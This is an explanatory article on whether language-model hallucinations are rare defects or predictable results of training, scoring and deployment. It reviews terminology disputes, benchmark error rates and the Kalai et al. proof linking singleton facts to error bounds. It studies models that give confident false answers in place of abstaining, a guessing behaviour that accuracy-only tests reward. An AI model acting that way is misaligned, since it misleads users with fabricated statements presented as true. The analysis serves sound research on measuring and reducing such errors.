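# Whether AI errors such as hallucinations are rare anomalies or predictable outcomes of system design

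## Two explanations of AI errors and the terms they use

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true. Researchers disagree about how to explain hallucinations. According to the defect explanation, the model has failed to do what it was built to do, and a repair or a better model will remove the error. According to the design explanation, the error results from choices about training, scoring or deployment, and the system is working as built. Communications of the ACM's *LLM Hallucinations* found that some researchers regard hallucinations as a bug to fix and others as a feature to accept.

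In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking three chatbots, on 11 November 2025, what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT (GPT-5) offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not abbreviate to PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

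Someone who holds the defect explanation would count these as three failures, because people consult a chatbot to get correct answers. On this view, the models lacked a fact or could not access it, and a later model with more knowledge will presumably answer correctly. McKissock (2025), in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, recalls that people often described hallucinations this way, as a bug that the newest version would soon fix.

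According to the design explanation, nothing broke. A program that continues text in likely ways was given a four-letter acronym it had little information about, and it produced something that resembles an expansion. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made this case early, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They cited ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars and wrote that "it's behaving exactly as it was designed to." Dumit and Roepstorff take the same position in *AI hallucinations are a feature of LLM design, not a bug* (2025). On this view, even newer models will keep making the same kind of error with obscure acronyms unless developers change how they train or score the models or deployers change how they use them.

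### How a model is trained and used

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across a very large corpus. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and must approximate their overall pattern. The resulting base model works like a very capable autocomplete. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it may well supply a date even if his birthday never appeared in the corpus, because a date usually follows such words. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes how the software can also pick at random among several likely tokens, instead of always choosing the likeliest, to imitate the variety of human writing. The same question can therefore get different answers. When OpenAI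 asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it got three different dates, all wrong.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples, human preferences between answers, or rewards. Pantsar and Fabry identify three aims of this stage for ChatGPT: producing coherent language, being factually accurate, and avoiding harmful output.

Much of the disagreement between the two explanations comes from different meanings of "built to do". Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The PGGB answers are failures by that ranking but ordinary output by the standard of next-word prediction. Both descriptions are accurate, so citing either one settles little. Evidence can settle the more practical question of whether errors go away when someone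 repairs or enlarges the model, or only when someone changes the training, the scoring or the deployment.

A model can also abstain, which means replying with something like "I don't know" instead of answering. To abstain at the right moments, it needs some measure of its own reliability. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same is true of her other forecasts at their own percentages, even though she cannot tell in advance which days will be wet.

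A model can likewise be well calibrated and ignorant. OpenAI notes that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer. Calibration alone does not protect users, however. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration is a property of probabilities inside the model, which users do not see unless something in the system communicates them.

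The company that trains a model is its developer, which EU law calls a "provider". A deployer is the company or person that uses the model in a product or at work. If a bank adds a developer's model to its help page, the bank is the deployer and the customer who asks the model a question is the user. These roles can overlap. OpenAI develops GPT-5 and also deploys it in ChatGPT. An accountant who drafts a client's letter with ChatGPT is both a user and a deployer.

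### Three meanings of "rare anomaly"

A person who calls hallucinations rare anomalies may mean that they are infrequent, that they have no known cause, or that nobody can foresee them. People often make these claims together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Car accidents illustrate the difference. Most drivers get through a year without a crash, and investigators can often explain the crashes that do happen. An insurer with tables of past accidents, sorted by factors such as the driver's age and the type of car, can estimate before the year begins how many claims it will receive, but not which drivers will make them. Crashes are therefore rare for any one driver, reasonably well understood, and predictable in aggregate.

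Hallucinations are similarly predictable in kind but not in detail. A person who knew how these models work could have expected them to invent expansions of some obscure acronyms, but nobody would have predicted that PGGB would become a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. The kinds of error also depend on whether there is a pattern to learn. OpenAI explains that spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors there disappear as models grow, whereas a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a lower limit on how often a base model will err on such facts.

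Insurers have an advantage over anyone forecasting a chatbot's errors, because roads and drivers change slowly while developers often replace their models. A benchmark's fixed questions also differ from those any particular user will ask, as Müller and colleagues observe. An error rate measured on one model with one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a different model or different questions. The kind of error probably carries over better than the rate.

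Of the three claims, the one about causes has the least support. OpenAI lists the idea that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch" among common misconceptions. Müller and colleagues describe three explanations of their causes from the research literature, which they regard as complementary. The first, a statistical one, is that next-word prediction makes some false statements likely, and tests that count only correct answers then reward guessing. The second, from the theory of computation, is that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The third is that post-training on human preferences leads to errors, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The explanations differ on how far developers can reduce errors.

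How often hallucinations occur has to be measured. Even a proof that they are inevitable would not settle it, because a single input on which the model errs is enough to make that claim true. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction and offers a comparison with computing in general, where infinitely many mathematical functions cannot be computed by any computer, yet computers are still very useful. A developer could fully accept the design explanation and still argue, from measured rates, that its model rarely errs.

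### What each explanation predicts

Supporters of the design explanation disagree about which part of the design is to blame. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models, which relates tokens only to other tokens and not to the world. It rejects the view that hallucination is a "stochastic defect", a by-product of noisy training or gaps in the data. If the paper is right, language models will hallucinate for as long as they use this architecture. Kalai and colleagues instead blame training objectives and the incentives that tests create, and they deny that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models.

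McKissock takes OpenAI's research to show that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable. OpenAI itself rejects that conclusion, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI's reading is better here, because a model does not have to give a false answer even when a question is unanswerable.

The version in which training and incentives cause errors is easier to test, because developers can change incentives without changing the architecture. It also makes different predictions from the defect explanation.

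| Change | Defect explanation | Design explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Errors of every kind shrink toward zero | Misspellings and other breaks in a pattern disappear; false statements about rarely mentioned facts continue wherever the model still answers |
| Incentives that favor abstention | Little effect, because the model still lacks the fact or the ability | Abstentions replace many wrong answers, with no gain in knowledge |
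| A changed prompt | New wording may bring out a fact that the model has learned but failed to give | A prompt that states the cost of a wrong answer brings more abstentions |
| A software repair | Errors stop once engineers find and fix the fault | Errors caused by the fault stop; other hallucinations continue as before |

The row on prompts separates the explanations least cleanly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, and also varied the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words. If the model answered any version correctly, they classed the original error as a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the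 model never answered correctly and never expressed doubt, they classed the error as a "confabulation".

Both kinds of error occurred. Kim and colleagues suggest that semantic illusions, in which a model fails to give a fact it could reach, arise when associations in the wording of a prompt dominate next-word prediction. On that account, the system is working as built, even though the error looks like a defect. Rewording a question therefore helps show whether the model can reach a fact, but it provides less evidence about which explanation is correct. Stating the stakes in the prompt is more informative. When Kalai and colleagues told four models how much credit an abstention would earn, the models abstained more as the credit rose, which fits the design explanation better.

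The last row concerns malfunctions. A malfunction is an error that appears because software or a setting departs from its specification, and it stops when engineers correct the software or setting. The defect explanation does not depend on the meanings that product liability law gives the word "defect". Pantsar and Fabry consider bugs and hardware faults an unlikely source of the usual factual mistakes. They think pretraining and post-training miss some of the patterns that accurate answers require, and that with so much data and limited resources for post-training, mistakes are "bound to happen". They reason from how chatbots work and did not examine records of actual faults, so their argument does not establish how often malfunctions contribute to the errors that users meet.

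### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Part of the dispute between the two explanations is about vocabulary. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception with no external stimulus. Researchers in language processing and image enhancement had borrowed the word by the 1980s, according to Undark. Critics object that it suggests a perceiver whose senses normally work. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article, illustrates the objection with the dagger that Macbeth sees floating before him. Macbeth's eyes are almost always reliable, but this time they have failed. The article argues that a language model never had such a connection to the world. If so, the metaphor implicitly favors the defect explanation, because it presents a falsehood as a lapse in a process that normally tracks the truth.

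"Confabulation" is the clinical term for a false memory that fills a gap without any intent to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't refer to the senses, which *Confabulation* (2024) gives as one reason for the term's growing popularity. It adds that people regard the term as more considerate toward those with mental health disorders. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, writing in Undark, thought "confabulation" more accurate than "hallucination" because a model does cover gaps in its training data, but they objected that it too implies a malfunction. Pantsar and Fabry object that a person who confabulates in this sense misremembers his or her own past, and a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.

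Bergstrom and Ogbunu preferred "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. An obvious difficulty is that a program may not be capable of indifference. One answer, which Pantsar and Fabry summarize before rejecting the metaphor, is to call the output "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. In Undark, Bergstrom and Ogbunu instead attributed the intent to the people who design a system to impress its users without taking care over truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure a model's indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index", and treats hallucination as one form of bullshit. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a reply from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is itself a human metaphor and find "hallucinate"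 and "confabulate" more apt.

The practical complaint about the word "hallucination" concerns blame. Scientific American warns that people who attribute agency to a chatbot may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, argues that the word makes an error sound like an unknowable glitch and "lets developers and companies off the hook" for what he calls a predictable failure mode. The worry is reasonable, but neither article offers evidence that the word leads readers to blame companies less. Switching to "bullshit" would not obviously help, since a chatbot that bullshits sounds at least as much like an agent as one that hallucinates.

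The term "hallucination" is still useful because, in its ordinary technical use, it applies only to false answers. On the account in Scientific American, a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has similarly said that hallucination is in some sense "all LLMs do", and that people apply the label only when the output is factually wrong. That may be a fair description of the process, but someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose needs to know which answers are false. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term for confident wrong answers and count replies that express uncertainty separately. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, defined the term as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 authors they surveyed agreed that uncertainty belongs in its own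 category. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

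## How often current systems state falsehoods

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a set of difficult factual questions. The company's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, more than any other model, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. Those figures add up to 143%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. A reader needs to know what the testers divided the errors by to judge whether hallucinations are rare.

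### Choosing the denominator

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to test both what models can recall and whether they recognize gaps in their knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, a program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

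A model can answer a question correctly, wrongly or partly, or it can abstain. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

Out of 100 of these questions, GPT-5.5 gets 57 right. It gives wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, or about 37, and abstains or gives partial answers on the remaining six. Its error rate across all questions is therefore about 37%. This matches the benchmark's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which was 20 for GPT-5.5 (57 minus 37).

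For a user who already has an answer, the share of given answers that are wrong may be more useful than the error rate across all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, GPT-5.5 answered about 94 of every 100 questions and got 37 wrong, so 39% of its answers were wrong. The two figures are close because GPT-5.5 hardly ever abstained, and they will differ more for most models.

These percentages are easy to confuse. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure equals 86 divided by 57, but the two percentages have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about two wrong answers for every three right ones. The mistake makes the model appear to have been wrong more often than right.

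The denominator also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% on the same test, so GPT-5.5 looks about 2.4 times as bad. To compare their error rates, one needs Opus 4.7's accuracy, which follows from its net score of 26. If *a* is accuracy, *r* the rate of wrong answers in place of abstention and *n* the net score, all as fractions, then

*n* = *a* − *r*(1 − *a*), and so *a* = (*n* + *r*) / (1 + *r*).

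For Opus 4.7 this gives 0.62 / 1.36, or about 46% right and about 20% wrong. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to nearly twice as many questions, but it also answered about 11 more in every hundred correctly. On these numbers, Opus 4.7 is better if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true for drug doses but not for pub quizzes.

A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with limited knowledge.

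### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 the company revised the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revision removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, and most models score lower as a result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new board with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

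OpenAI's newest models behave similarly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's 79%, so Astra must have answered at least 12% of all questions wrongly.

By contrast, two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have rates of only 4% at certain settings for how much they reason before answering. At that rate, Carbon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, even if it got none right. But it also left roughly a third or more of the questions without a full answer, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2. We can infer this from the net scores on the Artificial Analysis board. The three highest, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's is at most 64. By the formula above, its accuracy at that setting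 is then at most about 65%.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers in place of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original, April 2026 | about 46% | about 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original, April 2026 | about 55% | about 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original, April 2026 | 57% | about 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, September 2026 | 67% | about 24% | 73% |
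| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, late 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | v1.1, November 2026 | below 79% | at least 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium setting | v1.1, late 2026 | at most about 65% | at most about 4% | 4% |

The figures marked "about", "at least" and "at most" come from applying the same arithmetic to the published scores. Rounding could move them by about a point, or by several points for Fable 5.2's 57%.

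Models released within weeks of each other thus differ more than tenfold in how often they give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. Greater knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the model with the lowest rate knows less, or at least answers less, than the leader. The gap fits the design explanation, which predicts that a model can replace wrong answers with abstentions without knowing more. It does not show how Google lowered the rate.

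Developers may have trained their models on the questions in any published test. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. Scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so memorized answers do not explain the results.

None of these percentages estimates how often a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary use. The benchmark consists of difficult questions, and the revision made it harder by discarding ones that most models could handle. A test maintained this way will keep producing substantial error rates however good models become. It is useful for comparing models and finding out what they do at the limits of their knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often users ask questions near those limits.

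### Whether rates have fallen

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. All the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. The top score rose to 33 by April 2026, held by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and to 44 by September, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Astra's factuality as state-of-the-art, and the September leaderboard supports that claim, though Astra led by only one point. Fable 5.2's score of 67 was on the harder version of the test.

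Most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2 were each the most accurate model of their time, and the error rate fell from about 37% for GPT-5.5 to about 12% for Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had guessed as often as GPT-5.5, which gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it could not get right, its error rate would have been about 18%. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for roughly 19 of the 25 points, and more frequent abstention for the other six. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and were tested on different versions of the test. But Artificial Analysis found the same pattern within one company. GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4, largely from greater knowledge, while how often it guessed changed only modestly.

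Abstention has not improved steadily, and at Anthropic it got worse for a while. Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported 50% for Opus 5, because it tends to answer more often when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, a record at the time, but its rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5.

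Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5, but its net score did not change because its wrong answers increased by the same amount. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the error rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%.

These trends partly support the defect explanation. Better models know more, including facts that their 2025 predecessors did not. If the trend continues, the error rate on any fixed set of questions could become very small. The behavior that the design explanation emphasizes has been harder to reduce. When Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the right answer to one of these questions, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

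### Easy questions asked more than once

Hard questions might give an unfair picture of how often models err. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, an error rate that seems close to "rare" in the ordinary sense.

The researchers then gave a model credit only if it was right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Under that rule, the five best models averaged 86%. Many failures appeared or disappeared when a question was repeated or slightly reworded, so the stricter rule made more difference than it would have if each model had always missed the same few questions. A single correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model will answer the same question correctly for the next user.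 Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

This exam also has a selection effect, because the researchers built its questions from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The questions are easy for people but are not a random sample of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misreading a picture can produce a confident falsehood, but it is a different problem from inventing the meaning of an acronym, and someone who only types questions will rarely encounter it. The drop from the high nineties to 86% is probably a better measure of how unstable models are than of how often they make up facts.

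### Measurements of products in use

People mostly use models through products, which may supply documents or search the web before the model answers. A model's measured error rate can differ widely depending on whether it has such material. Two figures circulate as GPT-5.5's "hallucination rate". One is the 86% rate on AA-Omniscience, where the model had to rely on recall. The other is 9.3%, which CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, listed as the model's result on the company Vectara's May 2026 leaderboard. Vectara gives models a document to summarize and counts the summaries that contain something the document does not support.

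Google's FACTS benchmark avoids some of this confusion by giving separate scores. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, one of its four components tests whether a model can answer from a supplied document without adding anything, and another tests what the model knows unaided. The first score is the relevant one for a newsroom that wants summaries of council minutes, but a good result there is little evidence that the model can be trusted with a question about the mayor's career.

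Audits of finished products come closer to measuring what users see. A 2026 audit of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, found about 91% of them accurate. But many of the accurate summaries linked to pages that did not support what they stated. A reader who checks those links can't tell a correct summary from an invented one, so audits need to measure support separately from accuracy.

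The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published much worse results in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This is not a hallucination rate, because the journalists also counted missing or misleading sources, opinion presented as fact and lack of context. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, which included outdated as well as invented information, affected 20%.

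The 20% and the 9% implied by the Google audit do not contradict each other. News changes daily, so a model can easily repeat something that was true last month, and professional editors working on their own subjects will notice more errors than a grader with an answer key. The broadcasters' study also covers products that are now more than a year old. Its strength is that people who knew the stories read whole answers. However, journalists chose the questions, and a service whose users mostly ask about recipes or spreadsheets could do much better or worse.

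Unlike outsiders, developers have access to real conversations. The chapter on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers performance in cases that users flagged. Such cases are useful for checking whether a new model avoids mistakes that bothered someone, but they over-represent errors that people noticed. They leave out fluent fabrications that nobody questioned, which are the errors most likely to do harm. Estimating the overall rate of errors would require checking every factual statement in a random sample of ordinary conversations, which is slow and expensive.

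### Small rates at large volume

Whether a 9% error rate makes errors rare depends partly on how many summaries a system produces. If a search engine showed 100 million summaries a day at that rate, nine million would be wrong. Even at 99.9% accuracy, 100,000 a day would be wrong.

At an error rate of 1%, a person who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day will get a wrong answer about once every five days, or 73 times a year. At 0.1%, that falls to about seven times a year, and the user might well call each error an anomaly. The company running the service, like the car insurer, could still predict the daily total.

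These calculations assume that a measured error rate carries over to ordinary use. They also count every error equally, and an error rate alone does not show what share of the errors are serious. Most of nine million wrong summaries might misstate a film's running time or an actor's age, while a handful might misstate the safe dose of a medicine.

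## How learning from text produces false statements

A language model can learn to repeat the false statements in its training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a base model toward falsehoods even if every sentence in that data is true. They published the argument as a preprint in 2025 and a revised version in Nature in 2026.

Any such proof has to allow for models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, gives two examples. One, which the notes describe as completely untrained, replies "I don't know" to everything. The other, described as perfectly trained, has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and so produces only true statements. Real models, trained a finite amount on a finite amount of text, fall between the two.

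### Judging statements and generating them

The argument connects generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Plausible statements of one kind, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1", are divided into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. For the birthdays of 1,000 people, ignoring leap days, *V* has 1,000 members and *E* has 364,000. A base model produces each statement with some probability, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability of the statements in *E*.

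Now imagine using the same model to sit an exam. Half of the exam consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random. An examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement. If it exceeds 1/|*E*|, here 1 in 364,000, the examiner marks the statement as valid, and otherwise as an error. Let *m* be the share of the exam that this procedure gets wrong. Theorem 1 in the Nature version then states that

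*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of the two sets, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The theorem holds even if nobody runs the exam. The exam is a way of showing that a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will also generate errors.

A numerical example shows where the formula's terms come from. Suppose the examiner never accepts a false birthday but rejects true ones that make up 20% of the training text. True statements are half of the exam, so *m* is 10%. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the cutoff also make up 20% of its output. Only 1,000 true statements exist, and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1 in 364,000, so the true statements below the cutoff make up less than 0.3% of the output. At least 19.7% of the output must therefore be false, which is what the formula gives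 when *δ* is zero.

The examiner can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a false statement. Any false statement above the cutoff makes up more than 1/|*E*| of the model's output but half of 1/|*E*| of the exam. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to *m*, so the factor of two holds for both kinds of mistake.

The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. In the example, if a model put only 19% of its output below the cutoff, *δ* would be one percentage point and the lower limit on the model's error rate would fall to 18.7%.

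Pretraining keeps *δ* small because a gap makes the model's predictions worse. Cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is higher when the model gives less probability to the text that occurred. Suppose statements above the cutoff take up 85% of a model's output but only 80% of the text. Moving a little probability from them to the statements below the cutoff would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss with respect to this rescaling has magnitude *δ*. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore have a *δ* near zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

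Measurements are consistent with this. The OpenAI preprint reproduces two charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

A small *δ* is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. The proof applies to any program fitted to a distribution of text. It does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on any particular neural network, which is why OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucination comes merely from autocomplete.

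### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 gives a useful number only if someone can work out how hard the exam is. Kalai and colleagues work this out for "arbitrary facts" such as birthdays. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes contains the correct answer and sometimes an abstention, which also counts as valid.

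A model can memorize the answers it has seen, so the difficulty lies in questions that the training text never answers. A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate their share. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of which were the only one of their species, can estimate that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, called the singleton rate (*sr*), estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the training text never stated.

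For those unseen facts the model's probabilities cannot depend on the answer. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues therefore imagines drawing the correct date only after training has finished. On such questions the examiner does no better on average than someone tossing a coin, so *m* is at least about half of their share. Theorem 1 doubles *m*, which brings the limit back to roughly the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

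*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (min |*E*<sub>c</sub>| in the paper's notation). The term 2/*k* corresponds to |*V*|/|*E*|, since each question has two valid replies, the correct answer and an abstention. The term with *N* allows for luck in which facts happened to enter the training data.

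Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so 2/*k* is about 0.005. The result then depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples (*N*) | Allowance for luck | Lower limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none, since the result is negative |
| 1 million | 0.118 | about 0.08 − *δ* |
| 10 million | 0.042 | about 0.15 − *δ* |
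| 100 million | 0.015 | about 0.18 − *δ* |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result more simply, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for very large datasets, but with a million examples the proven minimum is less than half as high. The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real corpus.

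A matching result in the supplement gives an upper limit on the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. It uses a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. For questions whose answers it hasn't seen, the model abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, its error rate would be at most about 0.201. So the lowest achievable error rate in this setting is between roughly 18% and 20%.

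Under the same model, adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because people write those words when they themselves lack an answer. A language model that imitates them will abstain on each question about as often as they do, regardless of which facts are missing from its own training data.

By contrast, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula gives no lower limit on the error rate. This does not guarantee correct answers, but models rarely get capitals wrong. The risk of error is similarly low for Einstein's birthday, but higher for the birthday of someone who appears in the data only once, in an obituary.

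The limit holds for any training algorithm, so a larger model trained on the same text cannot hallucinate at a rate below it while staying calibrated. This counts against the form of the defect explanation in which a larger model would fix the problem. More text may help by repeating facts that previously appeared only once, but it will usually add new facts that appear only once.

### Models badly suited to a task

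Some hallucinations concern facts that are neither rare nor arbitrary. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1. Counting is easy for anyone who can see the letters, but a language model receives the word as tokens, which in this case might be D, EEP, SEE and K.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to "poor models". Theorem 1 covers them as well. If no setting of a model's parameters would let it pass the exam, *m* is large however much data it has. Their clearest illustration is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two sentences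 are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows. A model that can use earlier words can choose correctly based on "She" or "He".

Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though authors, libraries and other scholars mention the same works repeatedly, so the share of works that appear only once in the training data (the singleton rate) should be low. OpenAI asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. They gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and two of the answers named Harvard or MIT. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, but they have not tested this explanation. They note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

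Errors of this kind come close to what the defect explanation describes. The facts were available, the model handled them badly, and a better model should do better. In the letter-counting case, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted one D. The preprint concludes that R1 is the better model for the task, assuming that the two models had similar training data. One could still call the use of tokens a design choice, but developers can remove its bad effects without teaching the model to abstain.

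The OpenAI preprint lists other causes more briefly. Some tasks, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, require more computation than any model can perform. Other questions differ from anything in the training data. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may follow the more familiar version of the riddle. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, although post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

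### A test with controlled data

Testing the singleton bound on a commercial model would require knowing how often each fact occurs in its training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built data sets in which they controlled how often facts were repeated. They tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, in which the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from small terms.

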